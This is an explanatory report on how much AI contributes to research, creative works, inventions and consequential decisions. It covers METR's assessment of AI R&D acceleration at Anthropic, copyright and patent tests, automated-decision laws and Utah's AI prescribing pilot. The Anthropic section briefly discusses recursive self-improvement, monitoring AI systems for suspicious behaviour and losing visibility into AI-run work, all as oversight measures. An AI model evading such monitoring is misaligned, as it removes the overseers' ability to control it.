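Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4× when METR included other developers. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than its rivals do, in which case the 1.4× figure could understate its real progress. Allowing for this uncertainty, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and the models may be improving more slowly at work without clear right answers.

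Outsiders would have had trouble getting this result from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models could fit a story of one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding unreleased models made that story untenable and raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

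### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A faster trend alone doesn't show what caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

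That estimate allows a comparison between the actual pace and the pace without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. AI has then made the company 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. At the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times its earlier level for AI alone to have doubled it.

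Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold therefore depends on how strictly one reads it. A strict reading would require twice the pace the company could have expected without AI, and twice the historical rate is less than that. But Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% would surely be substantial.

Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included forecasts for future models. Mowshowitz regretted that the redactions also covered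 METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, but gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation. He suggested that Congress demand the full report.

The redactions are hard to avoid with a threshold of this kind, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research also shows its rivals how to do the same. A regulator with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality could see that evidence, but Anthropic chose what METR could publish.

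### Above the threshold with low risk

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

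These positions are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. A company that improves its models twice as fast reaches next year's capabilities in six months. Its existing models are no more dangerous, but a safety team that needs a year to prepare for those new capabilities now has only six months.

After reading the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra went further and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as the work of colleagues.

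Mowshowitz agreed with METR's main findings and criticised people who were surprised by them. One of them, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that their research was accelerating. He also noted that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The low present risk reassured him much less than it did METR, because a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

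### Declaring the threshold met in advance

Anthropic changed its public position in stages. On 26 October, in the first version of its share-offering document, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

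The admission about the past is a good argument for acting on expectations, because a company that waits for the trend to become clear will make its safety decisions late. If the pace doubles and Anthropic needs six months of new models to be sure, by then it will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year, and the research behind the next models will already be under way.

But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It used its forecast to declare the threshold met, which if anything went against its commercial interest. Another company could just as easily use an optimistic forecast to put off the same decision.

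Crossing the threshold triggers several planned measures but no automatic halt. Anthropic aims to record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. This responds to a risk Anthropic described to investors, that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own work as Claude does more of it. The company also plans more ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all participants in its bug-bounty programme combined.

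The determination also satisfies one condition of the delay clauses. But the first clause requires a delay only if no competitor is close behind, and at present one probably is.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies combine the same ingredients differently:

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
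| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI speeds up AI development so that progress is substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |

OpenAI's lower threshold measures help to researchers, so a company could cross it without any change in the pace of progress. Its higher threshold requires progress to be five times as fast, a far greater speedup than any METR found at Anthropic. If the baseline is a scale-up of 9× a year, five times that pace would be about 59,000× in a year. Google DeepMind's lower threshold is close to Anthropic's pace test but has no number, so the company must decide what "substantially" means. That threshold also doesn't specify the date of its historical baseline, while OpenAI compares progress with 2024.

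In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. At the end of November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

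Both statements could be true. AI can be a major factor in progress while the trend stays the same if it is making gains that researchers would otherwise have made themselves. That would not cross the threshold under Anthropic's July clarification.

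## How much a human must contribute to own a work or an invention

Anthropic had to estimate how much of a whole company's research progress came from AI. Copyright and patent offices make a similar judgment about a single picture or molecule, usually with far less evidence. Only a person who contributes enough can own the result and stop others from copying it for years or decades. The tests are standards, and no statute sets a numerical threshold.

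### A picture with no human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, Thaler wrote on the form that a machine had created the picture autonomously. He named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself only as the owner, and the US Copyright Office refused the application.

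In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in Thaler v. Perlmutter. The judges held that a work must "be authored in the first instance by a human being". They relied on other parts of the Copyright Act, which measure the length of copyright by the author's lifetime and let an author's heirs inherit rights. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and run the program, but he raised this too late for the judges to decide it.

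The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court could still take up the human-authorship rule in a later case, according to *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Thaler's case settles little about ordinary users of AI, because he had told the Copyright Office that no human contributed to the work.

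### What the Copyright Office counts

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) sets out the Office's view of works made partly by humans and partly by AI. Copyright protects expression, such as particular words, lines and colours, but not ideas. If a customer describes a picture and a painter paints it, the painter is the author. The Office treats most prompts like the customer's description.

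The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over a work's expression. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* recounts the Office's example, in which it asked an image generator for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image included those things, but the model also determined the cat's breed, size, pose and facial expression and added an incongruous human hand.

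Repeating the prompt doesn't help a user claim copyright, because effort alone isn't enough, as the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory. Some generators let users fix a "seed", a starting number that makes the same prompt produce nearly the same picture again, but the model still fills in everything the prompt left out.

A person can own other contributions. If an artist feeds a drawing into an AI system and it remains visible in the output, the artist keeps copyright in that part. Copyright also covers creative selection, arrangement and editing of AI material, and the Copyright Alliance notes that minimal creativity is enough. Using AI to remove a crowd from a photograph or suggest ideas for a song doesn't affect the copyright in the finished work.

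The best argument against the Office's position comes from photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had made the image, because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and setting. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should likewise make its writer the author. The comparison is weak for a ten-word prompt but much stronger when a user specifies the pose, costume and setting and gets what they asked for.

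### Three contrasting registrations

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book "Zarya of the Dawn" and made its pictures with Midjourney, an AI image generator. The Copyright Office registered the whole comic in 2022, then learned from social media posts how Kashtanova had made it. In February 2023, the Office issued a narrower registration. The new registration covered the text and arrangement but not the images, as Mills (2026) notes in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. Anyone may therefore copy the Midjourney pictures individually without infringing Kashtanova's copyright, but may not reprint the comic.

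Jason Allen's "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen told the U.S. Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times, according to Reed Smith's *How to Navigate the Distinction Between AI-Generated Material and AI-Assistive* (2025). He then edited the image, and the Office accepted that his edits were creative. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says he could probably have registered the work by disclaiming the underlying Midjourney image. Allen got no registration because he wanted it to cover the whole image.

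Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" by repeatedly marking part of an image and having a model fill it in again. The finished picture combined about 35 AI-generated pieces. The US Copyright Office refused registration at first but granted it in January 2025, after Keirsey supplied a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

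Keirsey may well have spent less time than Allen, but an official could watch Keirsey decide where each piece went. Allen's 624 prompts left no comparable record that the Office would accept as his own expression.

Allen sued in federal court in Colorado. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he compares his use of AI to using a camera. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending in late May, and no ruling appears to have followed. Even a ruling for the Copyright Office might not settle how much prompting is enough, because the government argues that the judge should defer to how the Office applied the law to Allen's facts.

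### China and the United Kingdom

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached a different result on similar facts. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger had used the picture without permission. The court held that Li's choice of prompts and settings, and the adjustments Li made after seeing early results, reflected personal aesthetic judgment. It recognised Li as the author and awarded Li 500 yuan, about $70. The US Copyright Office would probably have treated the same choices as instructions to a machine.

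Since 1988, the United Kingdom has had a rule for works with no human author. The author of a "computer-generated" work is the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and the copyright lasts 50 years. Improvements in AI don't shrink what this rule protects, because the person doesn't have to supply any of the expression. But it can be hard to tell whether the user or the software company made the arrangements. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that a work be original, which courts have come to interpret as the author's own intellectual creation. In December 2024 the government proposed abolishing the protection unless it received evidence that the rule was useful.

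### Conception and the patent guidance

Thaler also applied for patents that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that only a human can be an inventor. The court did not decide how much a human must contribute to qualify as one.

American patent law bases inventorship on conception. An inventor must form "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in their own mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experiments.

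When several people work together, courts use the three Pannu factors, named after a 1998 case, to decide who is a joint inventor. Each person must:

1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or to reducing it to practice, which usually means making it and showing that it works;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the full invention;
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

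In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance applying the Pannu factors to people who invent with AI. It required at least one person to have contributed significantly to each claim, meaning each of the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Scraps Biden-Era AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance* (2025) explains that the USPTO withdrew the guidance in November 2025 on the grounds that the factors compare people and an AI cannot be a joint inventor.

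The replacement, the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), compares AI to laboratory equipment and research databases. An inventor may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others", so an AI that generates ideas may still be a tool. If only one person is involved, the examiner asks whether that person conceived the invention.

### One invention under both versions

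Suppose a chemist wants a drug to block an enzyme that bacteria use to survive an antibiotic. The chemist describes the problem to an AI, which proposes 40 molecules. The chemist picks three, makes them and tests them by standard methods. One works, and the chemist applies for a patent on it.

Under the 2024 guidance, the chemist would have had a weak case. Stating a problem did not count as a significant contribution, and recognising the value of an AI's answer or confirming it by routine tests did not necessarily count either. The chemist could reply that choosing three molecules out of 40 took judgment. Courts have also accepted that in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, sometimes nobody has a definite idea of an invention until an experiment succeeds.

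The 2025 guidance can support two answers. On a strict reading, the AI produced the complete idea and the chemist merely learned of it, so no human conceived the molecule and nobody can patent it. On a lenient reading, the AI was a tool, which may supply ideas, and the chemist formed a "specific, settled idea" of the molecule by choosing and testing it. The guidance has no example that settles the question.

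| What the chemist did | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Only stated the problem | Not an inventor | Not an inventor |
| Picked the AI's molecule and tested it by routine methods | Probably not an inventor | Unclear |
| Changed the molecule's structure so that it worked | Inventor | Inventor |
| Trained an AI specifically to solve this problem | Could be an inventor | Unclear |

The chemist will probably get past this test either way, because the Office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. But if the chemist later sues a competitor, the competitor can demand the chat records and argue in court that the patent has no valid inventor. The judge would have to follow the precedents on conception, but not the Office's guidance.

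Adding a second chemist could make it harder for anyone to qualify as an inventor. If one person states the problem and another chooses and tests the molecules, the Pannu factors apply, and each person's contribution must be significant when measured against the full invention. If the AI supplied the molecule, both contributions might be too small, although one chemist who did both jobs would not face that test.

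Lawyers disagree about how much changed in 2025. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the new guidance "a significant policy shift". Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions of the guidance interpret the same precedents, and attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. Rich and Borella are right about the law, but examiners decide far more applications than judges do, and the USPTO changed examiners' instructions after 21 months without a new statute or court decision.

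### Only the applicant knows

A copyright examiner sees a finished picture, and a patent examiner sees a description of a molecule, but neither can tell from these what the applicant did and what an AI did. The Copyright Office receives about half a million applications a year, so it cannot investigate many of them.

By January 2026 the Copyright Office had registered "thousands" of works made using AI. Even if that meant 9,000, all from the previous three years, they would make up only 0.6% of about 1.5 million applications. Many applicants have nothing to disclose, because they used AI only as an aid or kept a trivial amount of its output. Still, that share looks low for years in which image generators and chatbots became everyday tools.

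Applicants have good reason not to disclose their use of AI. Thaler lost after declaring that a machine had done everything, and Kashtanova lost part of a registration after posting about using Midjourney. The Patent Office tells examiners to reject every claim in an application that names an AI as an inventor, but if an application names only people, it presumes they are the true inventors. If a foreign application names a person and an AI together, the American version must list only the person.

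The law punishes some false claims. A copyright registration can fail in court if the owner knowingly left out facts that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it, and a patent that names the wrong inventors can be invalid. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) therefore advises companies to document what their people contributed. These penalties matter mainly for works valuable enough to sue over, since nobody is likely to demand the chat records behind an illustration that earned $200.

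Requiring better records would help honest applicants, as Keirsey's video helped him. The Beijing court has since rejected a claim by someone who could not document how they had made an AI picture. But the applicant controls the records, so a company could let an AI design a product, ask an employee to make a few visible changes, and keep careful notes of only those changes.

### As the models do more

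As AI does more of the work, copyright can protect less of the result, even if the law stays the same. Kashtanova wrote the story and laid out the pages of "Zarya of the Dawn", so the text and layout were still protected after the Copyright Office excluded the AI-generated pictures. Someone can now ask an AI for a complete comic, with text, pictures and layout. It might look just as good, but by the Office's reasoning the user would own none of it.

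Better models could also enlarge the protected part. The Office based its conclusion about prompts on "the functioning of current generally available technology". If a model reliably draws exactly what a two-page description specifies, the user controls much more of the expression than the Office did in its cat image. The Office could then change its view without waiting for Congress, though it has set no date to reconsider. Such a change would benefit people who want particular results, but people who are happy to delegate, which takes less work, would own less and less.

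Whether shrinking protection is a problem depends on why the law grants it. Some people told the Copyright Office that protecting AI output would encourage more works, while others feared that a flood of it would discourage human creators. If anyone can make a decent illustration in seconds, it's hard to see why the public should grant a long monopoly to get more illustrations.

Drugs are different because most of the cost comes after the molecule has been identified. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on clinical trials needs some protection from copycats, whether a chemist or an AI proposed the compound. The 2024 guidance could have blocked a patent on a useful drug because the cheapest step was automated. This is the best argument for the lenient reading of the 2025 guidance, although it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a human mind conceive the invention.

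### The person of ordinary skill

Patent law also has a test that can keep up with technology without amendment. When the inventor applied, the invention must not have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary worker in the field who knows the earlier publications and has normal abilities and tools. As ordinary workers get better tools, more inventions become obvious to them.

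Suppose a chemist in 2015 could have found the enzyme-blocking molecule only by screening 10,000 compounds over a year, with no good reason to expect success. By 2026, most laboratories in the field use a model that puts the molecule among 40 promising candidates, which a technician can test in a week. In KSR v. Teleflex (2007), the Supreme Court held that an invention may be obvious if it was one of a limited number of predictable options that a skilled person had good reason to try. Under the same statute, the molecule might therefore have qualified for a patent in 2015 but not in 2026.

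This test also gives applicants little reason to hide their use of AI. Under the Patent Act, how someone made an invention cannot count against its patentability. An examiner deciding whether the molecule was obvious therefore needs to know what chemists in the field could ordinarily do, not whether this chemist used an AI. The examiner can learn that from publications, product manuals and competitors.

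Gene patents are a partial precedent. In 1995 the Federal Circuit held that general methods for isolating genes did not make a particular DNA sequence obvious, even though researchers knew part of the protein it encoded. In 2009, in In re Kubin, it found a similar claim obvious because researchers could isolate the gene with techniques from a standard laboratory manual. Better techniques explain only part of the difference, since KSR had loosened the test for obviousness in between.

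No well-known court decision has yet raised the level of ordinary skill because workers in a field use generative AI. The USPTO asked for public comments on the question in April 2024, but its 2025 guidance covers only who counts as an inventor.

An examiner applying the test to AI in 2028 could not ask the latest model to solve a problem from 2026, because its training data might include the published patent application. The examiner would need a model from before the filing date, and evidence that people in the field commonly used it. A private model at one leading company shouldn't make patents harder for everyone else to get. Models also give different answers from one run to the next, so someone would have to decide whether a molecule that appears in one run out of a hundred was obvious.

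A higher level of ordinary skill would also make it easier to qualify as an inventor. Conception is complete when a person of ordinary skill could carry out the idea without extensive research. If that person has a capable AI, an inventor can leave more details unresolved and still have conceived the invention. Better AI tools could therefore help the chemist qualify as the molecule's inventor while making the molecule harder to patent.

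## How much a human must take part in a decision

An artist or inventor who leaves too much to an AI can lose rights. Laws on automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, a flat or a job interview, impose duties on companies that rely too much on a machine. These duties include explaining the software or letting people ask for a human. Legislators have worded the threshold in at least four ways, and under most of them a company can try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

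### Four tests of the human share

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" has long been a concern, because a single human click might take a decision outside the article. To prevent this, European data protection regulators have issued guidance under which human review counts only if the reviewer considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result.

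New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the law applies if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives the software's score 34% of the weight and experience and education 33% each, but not one that weights all three equally, even if the software calculated its score from the applicant's experience and education.

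Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a much lower threshold. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes it as regulating systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, housing, medical care and other services. An AI output met this test if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome.

California's privacy rules will apply to automated decisions from January 2027. They cover technology that companies use to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. A decision counts as human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, but California's privacy agency removed that part after businesses objected.

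### One manager and a thousand applicants

Suppose software scores 1,000 job applicants and recommends which to interview. A manager spends six seconds on each recommendation, finishes in 100 minutes and overrules the software eight times. At another company, a manager reads each application for five minutes before looking at the score. This takes 83 hours, and the second manager also overrules the software eight times.

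| Law | Six-second manager | Five-minute manager | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably covered, because the review is a token one | Probably not covered | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion | Probably not covered | In force |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Covered | Covered | Repealed before it took effect |
| California's privacy rules | Probably covered | Not covered | Apply from January 2027 |

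Both companies can show a regulator a named manager, a list of decisions and eight overrides. To tell them apart, the regulator would need to know how long each manager spent on the review and what they looked at. The first company saves more than 80 hours by skipping the real review, and it has a strong incentive to claim that its manager does the same work as the second company's.

Colorado's test avoided this problem because it did not depend on how carefully the manager worked. But it would have imposed the same duties whether an employer's staff read every application or none, so employers would have had less reason to pay for careful review.

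### When a score is already a decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

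On 7 December 2023, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out two of the court's reasons. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score in effect determined whether the applicant got the loan. Second, if only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, applicants would have lost their right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

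According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects to a particular decision.

After SCHUFA, a company cannot rely only on a human's final approval. In the hiring example, the six-second manager followed the software 992 times out of 1,000. If an outside company produced the scores, a court could treat each score as the decision. The ruling is harder to apply when an employer runs the software itself, because the court was concerned with a gap in legal protection when one company produces a score and another acts on it.

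"Strongly" is also a standard, and a high rate of agreement does not prove that anyone met it. The five-minute manager also agreed with the software 992 times, but reached those conclusions independently. An employer could tell the two managers apart by mixing 20 deliberately wrong scores into the 1,000 and counting how many each manager caught. None of the four laws requires this test.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package of changes to EU digital law, separate from the AI omnibus that amended the AI Act. The draft kept the word "solely" but listed the cases in which companies may automate decisions. It would also let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision. An employer with 1,000 applications could then more easily argue that it needed automated screening to choose whom to hire.

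The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and amended its version in 2025. A decision there now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and companies have more freedom to make such decisions if they provide safeguards. The new wording makes it harder to argue that the six-second manager's involvement counts, but someone still has to decide what "meaningful" requires. The human-oversight clause in the state laws on catastrophic AI risk has the same problem.

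### Colorado's rewrite before the deadline

Colorado's 2024 act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the act drew heavy industry criticism and a federal lawsuit, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

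The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). According to Particle News's summary, the definition covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in the decision and ranks, scores, recommends or otherwise shapes it. The law would probably cover both managers in the hiring example again.

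Legislators reworded the threshold but seem to have moved it only a little, and most of the relief for companies came from cutting the duties above it. Morrison Foerster describes the new regime as lighter but still broad. The original act had never applied to anyone, so legislators had no evidence about how well it protected people and were responding mainly to its expected cost. Still, a broad threshold is difficult to evade by adding a token human reviewer, and companies are more likely to tolerate it if crossing it mostly means giving notices and explanations.

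### What employers did in New York City

Under Local Law 144, each employer judges for itself whether the threshold applies. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates.

Fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit, but the others did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software at all. Others may have decided that their managers kept enough discretion for the law not to apply, and the law does not require employers to publish or explain that conclusion. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit was legally required.

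An employer also has reasons to resolve its doubts in its own favour. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American regulators often treat as a warning sign. The city does not require the employer to fix this, but a rejected applicant could use the published ratio in a discrimination lawsuit. The penalty for not publishing it is at most $1,500 per violation.

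The city did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency has agreed to adopt most of their recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

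Better enforcement should catch employers that post a defective audit, but it will do less about those that post none unless inspectors can demand records of how managers actually used the scores. A simple remedy would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses scoring software and, if it claims to fall below the threshold, to explain why.

### How reviewers behave

All but the broadest of these tests assume that a human who reviews an AI's recommendation will notice when it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) compared 41 policies that relied on this assumption with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and may add biases of their own.

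Green also objects that a nominal reviewer can make things worse. An agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it, then blame that human when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency, before adopting a particular algorithm, to show evidence that people can oversee it and to submit that evidence to public review.

Experiments with newer AI systems support the concern about deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers with no job to fill, so professional recruiters might behave differently.

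Expertise only partly protects people from bad AI advice. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic cases and chatbot advice to 44 physicians who had been trained in using AI. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice.

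Better AI may reduce the human's part in a decision. If software is wrong once in 10 cases, a reviewer gets regular practice at finding mistakes. If it is wrong once in 1,000, most of the reviewer's effort is wasted, and it is natural to stop looking. The reviewer then contributes less to the decision, even though the company has not changed its procedure or the reviewer's job description.

Human review probably works better after a complaint than before a decision. A rejected applicant who appeals can point to a qualification the software missed, so the reviewer knows where to look. But people can appeal only if they know software was involved, which is a good reason to require notice even when a human signs off on every decision.

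### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried an approach that plans for human involvement in decisions to decrease. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a list of approved topical treatments. It cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

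The state normally requires a licensed professional to make these decisions. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for this company and this product for 12 months. The physicians' part shrinks in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | To move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | At least four weeks, safety targets met, written state approval |
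| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription afterwards | At least eight weeks, safety targets met, written state approval |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample, plus every escalation or side effect | Last stage |

The targets include 95% agreement between the AI and physicians and no serious adverse events, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, while ABC News, citing the company, describes reviews at least once a week and then a 10% sample each month.

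Utah bases each reduction in oversight on results, whereas in the hiring example the manager's part can shrink without anyone noticing or approving it. Utah's agreement target may be easy to meet, since Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Physicians who defer to the AI would also raise the agreement rate. ABC News reports that two physicians independently review each prescription in the first stage, which should help if neither sees the other's answer.

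Whether an AI system meets an agreement target can depend on how agreement is defined. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and overall at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. Doctronic would miss a 95% target like Nolla's by the first measure but meet it by the second. Another Utah pilot has targets of more than 98% and then more than 99%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

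The safety target has a different weakness, because 100 patients are too few to reveal rare harm. If 2% of patients had a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 would be about 13%. This matters less for acne creams, the low-risk treatment Utah chose to begin with, than it would for heart drugs. Sampling in the third stage can also miss errors. If the AI makes two bad prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one, though the review of every side effect should catch some of the errors it misses.

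### What could move the pilot back

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a missed benchmark "stops the advance". The state can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again. The company must file monthly reports, and the state checks the key figures. A serious adverse event in the third stage could therefore lead the state to end the pilot, but the plan that ABC News describes would not automatically restore full physician review. The state and the company can agree in writing to restore it, and the company has good reason to agree because the state could otherwise shut the pilot down.

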